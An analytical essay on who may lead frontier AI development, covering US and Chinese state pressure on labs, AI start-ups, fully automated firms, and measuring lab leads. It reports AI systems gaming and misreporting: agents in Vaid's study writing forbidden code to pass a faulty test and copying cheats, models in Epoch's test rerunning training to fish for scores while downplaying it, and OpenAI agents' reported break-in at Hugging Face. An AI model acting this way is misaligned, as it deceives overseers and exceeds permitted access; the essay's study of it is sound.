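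They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) points out that Trump didn't announce any powers for the group. Clayton said the group would review existing law and consider what Congress might do. He expects oversight to develop through discussion with the industry, as it did in finance, and he regards speed as protection, saying "the risk of not being first is high."

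The members do have power through their ordinary jobs. Ferguson's agency can sue to stop a merger between labs, or choose not to. Michael wrote the memorandum on which Hegseth's case against Anthropic largely rested, and after Judge Lin's ruling he said that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". If the four agreed on what they wanted from a lab, they could put considerable pressure on it without any new authority. Clayton's comments suggest that they most want the labs to move quickly.

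Cheng and Katzke were right that the government would try to influence private labs before it tried to own one, but wrong about the order of its measures. The harshest came first, in March, when a dispute over contract terms led the government to blacklist a leading American developer. In June it held back two of that developer's models, and in September it accepted a promise of self-regulation with no penalties.

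### How China steers its labs

China's leading AI companies also belong mostly to private investors, but the state has more regular ways to influence them. Since August 2023, developers have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public. Officials check whether the system is safe and whether its answers are politically acceptable. The Communist Party has committees inside large companies, and regulators have tried to help Chinese chipmakers by discouraging purchases of some Nvidia chips.

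The state can also gain influence with very few shares. In 2021 a government-backed fund bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, a major AI developer and the owner of TikTok, and obtained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. Cheng and Katzke include such "golden shares", which carry special rights out of proportion to their value, among the levers they list.

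Chinese founders still make many important decisions. DeepSeek and Moonshot chose their own technical methods and released their models' weights, and several labs compete with each other. China therefore provides some evidence that a government can direct a private industry for years without taking it over. The evidence is weaker for the United States, where Anthropic could sue the government and win one of its cases. A Chinese company that openly refused the army's terms would have much less hope of winning in court.

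### Objections to state direction

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long argued that innovators shouldn't need government permission to try something new. In 2023 he opposed a proposal, which Sam Altman supported, for a federal agency to license powerful AI systems. Thierer expected licensing to slow development and protect large companies, which can afford lawyers and lobbyists, from smaller competitors. He would rather apply existing laws and deal with specific harms as they appear.

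These objections are especially strong against the informal control of 2026. Officials who meet a handful of companies in private, under rules nobody else can read, are likely to hear most about those companies' interests. A new firm would have no part in those meetings. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic also shows that an official can use a power meant for one purpose to win a dispute about something else.

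Supporters of regulation can answer that officials will intervene whether or not Congress passes a law on AI. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with an act written for steel mills and punished it under a law about sabotage. Rozenshtein argues that rules from Congress on military AI could have prevented the dispute. Published standards could leave a lab freer than unwritten expectations do, because its managers would know the requirements and could challenge officials who demanded more. Thierer might reply that a new law would add to officials' discretion without removing what they already have. That would depend on how Congress wrote the law, and Congress has passed very little legislation on AI so far.

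A government that owns part of a lab has a conflict of interest when it regulates that lab. If it held $70 billion of OpenAI shares and a delayed release cut their price by 10%, the government would lose $7 billion on paper, more than the administration has promised for the whole Genesis Mission. Officials might approve a model they had doubts about to protect the investment. They might also treat OpenAI better than Anthropic, if the government had no stake in Anthropic.

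The government already takes 21% of every profitable lab's taxable profits, a much larger share than a 5% stake would give it. The tax applies to all the labs, so it gives officials no reason to favour one over another, whereas a stake in a single lab would. Equal stakes in all of them, held by an independent fund, would mostly solve this problem. Officials would still gain when the whole industry grew faster, so the fund wouldn't make them more willing to slow it down.

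The government may also lack people who can direct this kind of research. The Commerce Department's testing centre got a new director in the spring after his predecessor, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly forced out four days into the job, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Officials need little expertise to block a release but a great deal to decide what a lab should build instead. State direction is therefore likely to consist mainly of vetoes, unless the government hires far more researchers or relies on AI for advice.

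### When a directed lab becomes a different form

Ownership is a poor guide to whether a lab is still a private developer. In 2008 the US government placed the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac under a conservator, who took over the powers of their directors and shareholders, though private investors kept their shares. At Intel, by contrast, the government became a large shareholder but left the managers in charge.

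In 2026 the US government held back Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It also tried to overrule Anthropic on how the armed forces could use Claude, but has so far failed. There is no public evidence that officials chose what any leading lab trained. Anthropic and OpenAI are still private developers in the sense that they decide what they build, though they have less freedom than they had in January.

A government that can block a lab's releases could eventually control its research too. If officials let a lab release only the models they had asked for, its executives would soon stop spending billions of dollars on other models. Whether this happens depends on the limits on the veto. A nuclear regulator can shut down an unsafe plant, but it has to apply safety standards and can't order the owner to make something other than electricity. A lab under similar rules would still direct its own work. It would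 lose that control if it needed approval for every project, on grounds that officials could change at will.

An order to train a model that the lab's executives don't want would be a clearer break. The government could give such orders for a while without permanently replacing the company. During the Second World War, the US government stopped Ford from making civilian cars and had it build bombers, and Ford returned to cars in 1945. Today a lab's researchers could resist such an order by resigning. If the lab were under government orders when AIs took over the research, resignations would no longer stop the work, and officials would have much less reason to hand control back.

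## The case that new firms take over, including firms staffed by AIs

A company that hardly anyone now takes seriously could also take the lead. OpenAI and Anthropic, which share the lead, both began as start-ups competing with a much richer laboratory. Investors have put about $17 billion into research start-ups founded since 2024, partly in the hope that one of them will rise the same way. More radically, today's labs could lose to companies with no human workers or managers.

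### How a start-up could overtake the leaders

To overtake Anthropic with far fewer chips, a start-up needs a better method, one that the leaders have some reason for not using already. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks such methods are still to be discovered. According to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), he said in a November 2025 interview that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when labs improved their models mainly by adding data and chips. He expects scaling to keep helping, but with smaller gains than in the past decade, so new ideas should matter most again.

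Evidence from the year since that interview doesn't support his argument. METR estimates that Anthropic, which has many chips, is now improving about twice as fast as it used to. Anthropic may also have found new ideas, but that would mean the leaders aren't neglecting research.

Established labs could still neglect a particular method, because a lab that can sell all its computing power loses income whenever it uses some to test an unproven idea. The best precedent for a challenger is OpenAI. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in 2017, but OpenAI used it to build the first hugely popular chatbot. OpenAI needed billions of dollars from Microsoft to do this, though, and Google later caught up.

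Continual learning is one candidate for a neglected method. Today's models can use a document someone gives them, but their weights stop changing when training ends, so the information is gone when the conversation ends. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) relays speculation that Sutskever's company has found a way to update the weights as the model reads, without damaging what it has already learned. Such a model could learn a job by doing it, and Globes suggests that scale would then matter less. The evidence is very thin, consisting of investors' hints and a post by a Toronto researcher who praised a model from a company he didn't name.

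People and money have been easier to find than a breakthrough. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with his OpenAI colleague Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple (Hetzner, Fortune, 2024). Within three months they had raised $1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion. Seven months later, investors valued the company at $32 billion, although it had no product.

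### The record of the new start-ups

The forecasting company FutureSearch, which worked on the timelines behind *AI 2027*, compares six of these start-ups in *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*. It counts a model as frontier if the model ranks in the top five on a recognised index or, for a lab that releases nothing, if experts and good reporting indicate that the model is in that class.

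| Start-up | Founder and date | Money raised | Models released by autumn 2026 | FutureSearch's median date for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, June 2024 | About $8 billion | None | April 2031 |
| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin, March 2024 | About $4.6 billion | Beam 1.0 | October 2031 |
| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati, February 2025 | Over $2 billion | Inkling series | January 2032 |
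| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, late 2025 | $1.1 billion | None | October 2036 |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean, August 2026 | First round still open | None | January 2038 |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, late 2025 | About $1 billion | None | June 2039 |

Of the new firms, SSI has the most money and has produced the least. It employs about 50 people and had released no model, product or paper by late November, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*. An investor had said a model would appear in August, but none did. Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in 2025, and when Sutskever refused, Meta hired Gross instead. In July 2026 Nvidia invested $5 billion in SSI and gave it priority access to Nvidia's next generation of chips. SSI expects this to increase its computing power tenfold within a year, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its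 compute* (Dina, 2026).

Outsiders can't tell whether a lab is hiding a breakthrough or hasn't had one. FutureSearch thinks there is a 40% chance that SSI will still have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028. Nvidia's investment is only weak evidence that SSI has promising research, because Nvidia will probably get much of the money back when SSI buys its chips.

Thinking Machines operates more like an ordinary business. Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started it with about two dozen researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind. It sells Tinker, a service customers use to adapt models to their needs, and its sales reportedly exceed $100 million a year. Its best model, Inkling 2 Small, scores 31 on Artificial Analysis's index, where a score of 51 ranks tenth, according to FutureSearch's *Forecasting Thinking Machines Lab's Revenue and Valuation*. In early November the company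 was reportedly close to raising another $5 billion at a valuation of $40 billion before the new money, but as of 25 November nobody had reported that the deal was complete.

Its trouble keeping people may matter more. Three of its co-founders went back to OpenAI in January 2026, and Lilian Weng, another member of the original team, followed in July. Researchers who leave a leading lab give start-ups their best chance, but the leading labs can hire them back.

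Reflection has grown to about 230 people and releases its models' weights. Its first model, Beam 1.0, scored 30 in October, when fifth place required 54. Reflection rents chips from SpaceX for $150 million a month under a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice. All the money Reflection has ever raised would cover about two and a half years of that rent.

The remaining three are trying different approaches, so a ranking of chatbots may be a poor way to judge them. Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, calls human data a fossil fuel and wants AI to learn from its own experience. LeCun doesn't believe language models can lead to human-level AI. Dean left Google after 27 years to automate the cycle of machine learning experiments, probably using other companies' models at first.

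None of the six has resources close to the leaders'. SSI's $8 billion would cover less than three months of Anthropic's payments to SpaceX at the rate reported for November.

### Could a start-up get there in time?

FutureSearch argues that anyone investing in these companies must doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development. If it does, the labs with the best AI will use it to get further ahead, and a start-up that reaches the frontier in 2031 will be too late.

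This is too hard on the investors, who can make money without owning the future leader. A bigger company might buy the start-up, or Thinking Machines might make a good profit from mid-ranking models. But FutureSearch is right about the timing. If AI research stops needing people between late 2027 and 2030, even the three best-placed start-ups will probably not have reached the top five by then, let alone first place.

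FutureSearch's dates are rough. It gives January 2032 for Thinking Machines' first frontier model on one page and June 2030 on another, and its two dates for SSI are ten months apart. Its range for SSI starts in November 2027, so it gives SSI about a one-in-ten chance of having a frontier model by then, despite SSI having only 50 employees.

A start-up with a breakthrough would also have to keep it secret. Harris and Harris's interviews suggest that a ten-minute conversation could give it away. If OpenAI learned SSI's method, it could use many times more chips than SSI to apply it. SSI's silence and tiny staff make sense for a company worried about this. A leader could also get the method by buying SSI, and Sutskever's idea would then succeed under another company's ownership.

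OpenAI took about eight years from its founding to gain a clear lead, and Anthropic shares first place after five. Based on that record, a start-up founded since 2024 has perhaps a 3% chance of leading if the endpoint comes by 2030. If the endpoint is 2040, the chance could easily be 20%, because several new methods and companies would have time to emerge.

### Dwarkesh Patel's fully automated firm

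New companies might grow much faster if they didn't have to hire anyone. Patel, the podcaster, describes such companies in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He assumes AI that can do almost anything a person can, and asks what happens when all of a company's workers and managers are AIs. He thinks the company will be able to do things with them that it can't do with people, because AIs are software. In his view, this matters more than how clever each AI will be, which gets too much attention.

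A firm staffed by AIs can copy its best workers. Google only ever had one Jeff Dean, but it could run a million copies of an AI with his skills. It could also copy a whole team that works well together and assign each copy to a different project. Training would cost less per worker too, because the firm pays for it once. If teaching an AI a new speciality costs $50 million and the firm runs 100,000 copies, each copy costs $500 to train. An AI firm might therefore be able to afford the equivalent of several doctorates for every worker, which no employer could afford for human staff.

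A firm staffed by AIs could merge what its copies learn. When an experienced employee leaves, much of what she knows leaves with her, and her replacement may need years to learn it. Patel imagines AI workers passing their knowledge to a central model as written summaries, in the model's internal code, or through direct changes to its weights. This depends on something like continual learning, which no lab has publicly shown working at that scale.

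The central model would also be the chief executive. Patel calls it "mega-Sundar", after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Pichai depends on reports that others have filtered, and he can't attend every meeting. Mega-Sundar would learn from every customer conversation and engineering decision, and copies of it would replace Google's 30,000 middle managers. Before buying a company, it could run thousands of simulations of how regulators and competitors would respond. But the simulations would only be as good as its understanding of regulators and competitors, and Patel doesn't say how it would check them.

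Firms staffed by AIs would spend money on computing power instead of salaries, since adding another AI would cost only the chips and electricity to run it. Patel thinks Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year running mega-Sundar alone, because a single good decision could be worth billions. New firms would no longer need to recruit famous researchers, but they would have to outbid the largest companies for chips.

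Finally, successful firms could copy themselves. Patel borrows this point from the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that excellent companies can't clone themselves and take over every market because they are made of people, whom nobody can copy. An AI firm could copy its whole organisation into a new industry and keep whichever versions did best. Patel expects much larger firms as a result, though not necessarily a single giant one, because internal plans can drift from reality and a firm needs profits and losses from outside to correct them.

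Patel says he is only 25% sure that such firms will work roughly this way, even assuming AI that can do nearly every job. The chance that new firms of this kind replace today's labs must be much lower.

In an article by Lichtenberg (2026), *‘The ideal number of human employees inside of any company is zero’*, the University of Chicago economist Alex Imas objects that if nobody has a job, nobody can buy what the companies make. That is a serious problem for an economy full of AI firms, but it wouldn't stop the first one, because a lab that dismissed a few thousand researchers would hardly affect its own sales.

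### When copies learn to cheat from one another

Patel expects copying AIs to solve the old management problem of employees having their own aims. Copies of one AI would all pursue the company's aims and communicate almost perfectly. But if one copy found a bad way to do its job, the others could learn it just as easily.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the tests used to check their code was wrong, so correct code failed it. They could act honestly by reporting the faulty test or submitting correct code anyway, or dishonestly by writing code to produce the wrong answer that the test required, which their instructions forbade.

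When agents using one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% did. An AI reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats, and nearly every cheat the agents saw was labeled "rejected", but about a third of the agents that saw a cheat still copied it.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Cheating among the other agents rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

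These results are a warning for anyone planning Patel's firm, because its agents would share far more than code. If mega-Sundar absorbed a dishonest shortcut along with everything else its copies had learned, every department could soon be using it. Human employees also copy one another's bad habits, but they don't all have the same mind, so some will probably refuse.

Vaid found that cheating stayed at 12% when honest agents in the networks warned the others about the faulty test. Replacing an agent with a fresh one also helped. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the extra cheating disappeared, but much cheating remained. A company can easily restart its AI workers, which it can't do with people.

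The choice of model mattered even more. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. Vaid mentions other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did, so this result may not hold for Claude models in general. He also planted the first cheat in most of his experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test. The study suggests that a firm staffed by copies of one model would be unusually exposed to that model's faults, but it gives no reason to think AI-only firms are impossible.

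### A slower route in which boards stay human

*A brief history of the automated corporation*, a piece of fiction subtitled *Looking back from 2041*, describes a much less dramatic change. Companies first use AI for single tasks, then rearrange their work so that AI can do more of it. Later they use AI to decide what to automate next. Managers watch closely for mistakes until that job is mostly automated too.

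The first companies with no human workers appear in 2032. They are mostly gimmicks and don't do very well, and their human boards act more or less as managers. Over the next few years AI takes over management at many companies, while people remain on the boards and in jobs that suit them. By 2041 AI essentially runs most new companies. Every country except two small ones still requires human directors, although many directors let AI do most of their work.

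The story isn't a forecast, and its dates already look late for AI labs. In it, automated research groups become successful only around 2040, whereas Lifland and colleagues expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027. One reader commented that if AI speeds up its own development enough, the gradual stage could be obsolete almost as soon as it begins. But the order of events is plausible. Companies are likely to automate work before management, and management before the board, because mistakes higher up do more damage and the law already requires people at the top.

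### How much of Anthropic's work AI already does

Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributed at Anthropic in September 2026, according to Infobae's report on the company's October share filing. That figure doesn't measure who decided what the code should do, and engineers now spend more of their time directing Claude and checking its work. They also contribute over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, but METR estimates that overall progress is only about twice as fast as before. Most of the extra code evidently contributes much less to progress than the old code did.

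Anthropic's more relevant measure is the share of its AI research and development that Claude "led", meaning that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. That share rose from less than 1% in February to about 26% in August. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of the measured work entirely by itself.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic got these figures. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task. A separate copy of Claude then graded the AI's part on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

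So Claude was grading Claude's work, and it might easily overrate work like its own. The rise from under 1% to 26% is harder to dismiss than either figure alone, if Anthropic graded both months the same way. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor these numbers.

AI also does some of the supervising. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and an automatic system blocked about one in 47,000 of them before the agent could act. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people read about 50 of those. In supervision, Anthropic already resembles Patel's description, with AIs watching AIs and a few people handling the worst cases. It is far from an AI-only firm, however, because people set its goals and run it.

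### Why the leading lab may become the AI-only firm

A new AI-only firm would need a model to run on. It could rent one from a leading company, but the leaders keep their newest models to themselves and can turn customers away, as Anthropic did with xAI in January. It could download an open-weight model, but even the best of those is well behind the leaders' models. Or it could train its own, but it would be short of chips, like other start-ups.

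Anthropic and OpenAI have an advantage over new firms because they can use their own new models months before anyone else, and can hand over a little more work to them each month. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes one future in which 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. In a further scenario, The Decoder reports, AI develops its own successors, and computing power is the only limit on their progress. Both could happen inside Anthropic rather than at a new firm.

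Patel's own reasoning supports the same conclusion. He argues that once anyone can copy skilled labour, a firm's advantage comes from the knowledge and data it keeps to itself. General Motors could hire or imitate Tesla's engineers, but it still wouldn't have Tesla's self-driving model or the millions of hours of driving used to train it. In *Looking back from 2041*, the biggest companies are also the best at starting new ones, because they have the most data on good management.

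If Anthropic's AIs came to choose what to build and its directors merely approved, the company would effectively be a new developer of frontier AI under the old name. Patel worries about this too, because the AIs running a company would know everything about it while its shareholders would still know almost nothing.

A newcomer's best chance would come from the leaders' caution. Human code review already slows Anthropic down, and a large company has good reasons to keep it. A small firm could accept more mistakes and let its AIs check their own work. It would have no staff to lay off and would not be risking $1.75 trillion of shareholders' money. If open-weight models also came close to the frontier and the firm could rent plenty of chips, it could grow very quickly.

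In most industries, a newcomer could also benefit from old companies being slow to adopt AI, but that won't help against companies whose business is making AI. The newcomer would also need working AI managers before AI research stops needing people, and no model in Epoch's November tests was good enough to count as an employee. A new AI-only firm therefore probably has a 1% chance or less of leading at the endpoint. Such firms have a better chance afterwards, in industries that are slower to change.

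### Who would be responsible for a firm without staff

An AI isn't a legal person, so nobody can sue it or send it to prison. The company that uses it is usually legally responsible for what it does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

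The directors are responsible too, and for now companies need human ones. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, allows only humans to be directors, and Britain requires every company to have at least one human director. Directors don't have to understand every decision, but they can be personally liable if they knowingly fail to supervise the company. Nobody knows how courts would apply that duty to a director whose AI managers make millions of decisions a day. The director might ask another AI to check those decisions, but would then have to trust the second AI.

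The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that people could avoid even this requirement by setting up an American limited liability company, writing an agreement that leaves its decisions to software, and then withdrawing. Other lawyers doubt that this would work, partly because many states dissolve such a company if it has no members for 90 days. A small firm with something to hide might try it, but a leading lab would have no reason to.

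Criminal law has a larger gap. American courts generally convict a company because one of its employees or agents committed a crime while working for it, and many crimes require intent. If a firm has no employees, prosecutors might have to show that a director or owner knew what the AI would do. Otherwise they would need a court to accept that software can have intent, or a new law that doesn't require intent.

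A civil claim is simpler, but winning it is worth little if the firm has no money. California could sue OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July because there was a rich company to sue. An AI-only firm might own little besides a contract for rented chips, and shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. Authorities could require such firms to buy insurance or hold money in reserve before they start operating.

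In *Looking back from 2041*, after scandals in 2036, the United States and the European Union make suppliers of AI services liable if their systems help a client break the law. The main suppliers then refuse that kind of work. Small, less scrupulous suppliers take it on and go bankrupt when the authorities catch their clients, but by then they have made enough money for their owners. A real law like this would also give the big labs a reason to decide who may run an AI-only firm on their models, and they could use the law to turn away potential competitors.

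## Does the leader pull away, or do rivals catch up?

A rival can replace the leading lab only if it catches up before AI research can be done without people. Anthropic has already caught up once, after OpenAI took an early lead with GPT-4. Some forecasters expect catching up to become much harder once AI does most of the leader's research, because each better model will help build the next one sooner. Others think rivals' own AI will speed up their research in the same way a few months later.

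### How to measure a lead

A rival's calendar lag is the number of months it takes to reach a capability the leader already has. Dborin explains in *Prediction* that the lag for open-weight models can be measured by taking the best open-weight model's score on a benchmark and finding when the best closed model first scored as high. The capability gap is the difference between two developers' scores at the same time.

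Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 when Anthropic released it on 9 November, according to the newsletter *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead was worth about four months of progress. But by 17 November, Epoch reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2. OpenAI must already have had a model about as good as Anthropic's, since it couldn't have done four months of research in eight days. The apparent lead therefore mostly reflected when the two companies released their models.

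Open-weight models are further behind. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, about six months behind. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index, and an average gap of 8 points. In cybersecurity, Epoch put the lag at six to seven months in October.

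The measured lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by four to six months on public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

One release can also change the lag greatly. On Artificial Analysis's index, the lag peaked at nearly ten months with the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?*. On the 17 benchmarks, it was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its next model, R1. Dborin predicted that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but Raschka calculated a three-month lag for that day.

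Closed models can also be far behind. In November, Artificial Analysis gave Meta's Muse Wonder 44 points on its index, compared with 65 for Fable 5.2. The comparison did not include Meta's strongest model, Muse Wonder Full. Still, Kimi, made by Moonshot, a much poorer company than Meta, had scored 46 in October.

All these scores leave out a lot of what matters in a research lab. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade. The best models now get nearly everything right on some benchmarks, which makes the differences between those models look smaller than they are. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models in October met 65% of the requirements on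 average on Epoch's more realistic office tasks, which include graphic design and planning research projects.

The most important omission is unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when its internal models are on the chart. The real lag between two labs is roughly:

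real lag = public lag + the leader's delay before release − the rival's delay before release

Release dates can understate the leader's lead. Suppose a rival's public models are three months behind. If the leader uses its models internally for four months before release and the rival does so for one, the rival is actually six months behind. These internal delays are invented because labs don't consistently publish the real ones. Anthropic's delay will probably grow soon because it has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

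### Why a constant lag can mean a growing gap

Suppose the leader improves by 14 points a year, and a rival follows exactly the same path three months later. The rival is always 3.5 points behind, because 14 × 3/12 = 3.5. If the leader doubles its pace to 28 points a year, and the rival does the same three months later, the gap grows to 7 points, even though the rival is still three months behind.

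The table shows where the two would be after a year, and adds a case in which the rival never speeds up.

| What happens during the year | Calendar lag at the end | Capability gap at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Neither speeds up | 3 months | 3.5 points |
| The leader doubles its pace, and the rival does so three months later | 3 months | 7 points |
| Only the leader doubles its pace | 7.5 months | 17.5 points |

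In the last case, the rival ends the year 10.5 points above the leader's starting score. The leader passed that level after four and a half months, so the rival is seven and a half months behind.

Faster research therefore doesn't lengthen the calendar lag unless something stops the rival from speeding up too. The leader could keep its best methods, and the models that do its research, to itself. It could also use its lead to sell a better product and spend the income on chips. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* put Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year and OpenAI's at three- or fourfold. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could also pull ahead by training continuously on feedback from people using their models. A developer whose users download the weights and run them elsewhere gets much less of that feedback.

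Whether the lag or the gap matters more depends on what the leader could do with its advantage. Aschenbrenner's fear that a few months could decide a war is about the gap, since faster progress would let the leader develop more new weapons in those months. The lag usually matters more for who develops frontier AI. A rival that reaches full automation three months after the leader is still a frontier developer, unless the leader uses those months to buy up the chips, win over the government or otherwise shut the rival out.

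### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether automation is already changing the race comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

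METR based its main public estimate on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores on this version have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

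When METR included models from every developer, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. An OpenAI model held Epoch's record until November, so Anthropic may also have been catching up for part of the period, and a lab that catches up improves faster than the frontier does.

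The public can't check most of this. METR wasn't allowed to describe key intermediate measurements, its estimates of progress in algorithms, or the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

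Rivals and governments that rely on what a lab publishes could easily underestimate its lead. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

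The redactions favour the leader, because secrecy could lengthen the calendar lag. But after a year in which Anthropic's pace roughly doubled, OpenAI was level with it on Epoch's index, and Raschka found that the best open-weight model was only about three months behind. The table's last row suggests that rivals would be further behind by now if only Anthropic had sped up. They have probably sped up too, unless Anthropic has an unreleased model much better than Fable 5.2. METR's result is therefore good evidence that the gap is growing between the fastest labs and any that can't keep up, but weak evidence that Anthropic is pulling away from OpenAI.

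### Can AI do the research by itself?

AI can speed up a lab's researchers long before it can replace them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe an Epoch test of whether AI can replace researchers. They chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training method recently discovered by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They then asked two models that had never seen the paper on this method to invent something comparable.

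Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics chip time and no internet access. It had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide when to stop. On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method made training much slower, and after Epoch adjusted for this, the figure fell to 15%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 devised a technique that did not improve performance.

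Both models also exaggerated their results. When their ideas didn't work, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns. A lab that used such models would need people to check every result, and would lose some of the time the AI had saved.

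Newer models probably had the paper in their training data, so Epoch could only test whether they could make the method work, not whether they would invent it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly recreating the human method, while Fable 5.1 abandoned its attempt to recreate it after several bad experiments. Neither matched the original result. Fable 5 didn't either, though Epoch gave it the text of the paper.

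In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A post on the case studies, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, argues that most benchmarks miss this weakness because they use narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. The two studies found similar problems, though they covered only two questions and one training method.

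These results don't contradict METR. AI that programs well may make a researcher much faster even if it has poor judgment about what to try. Epoch's main test also used models older than the ones now inside the labs, and Owen and Bye expect rapid improvement. For now, though, the tests favour the rivals, because the leader still needs its human researchers and a rival can hire them.

### How far could one project pull ahead?

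Doubling progress may require the researchers to work much more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

A lab improves its models by using more training compute and by finding better algorithms. If only algorithmic progress speeds up, overall progress speeds up by less. For example, if each source had supplied half of earlier progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

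Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter about equally, which gives:

progress in algorithms ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

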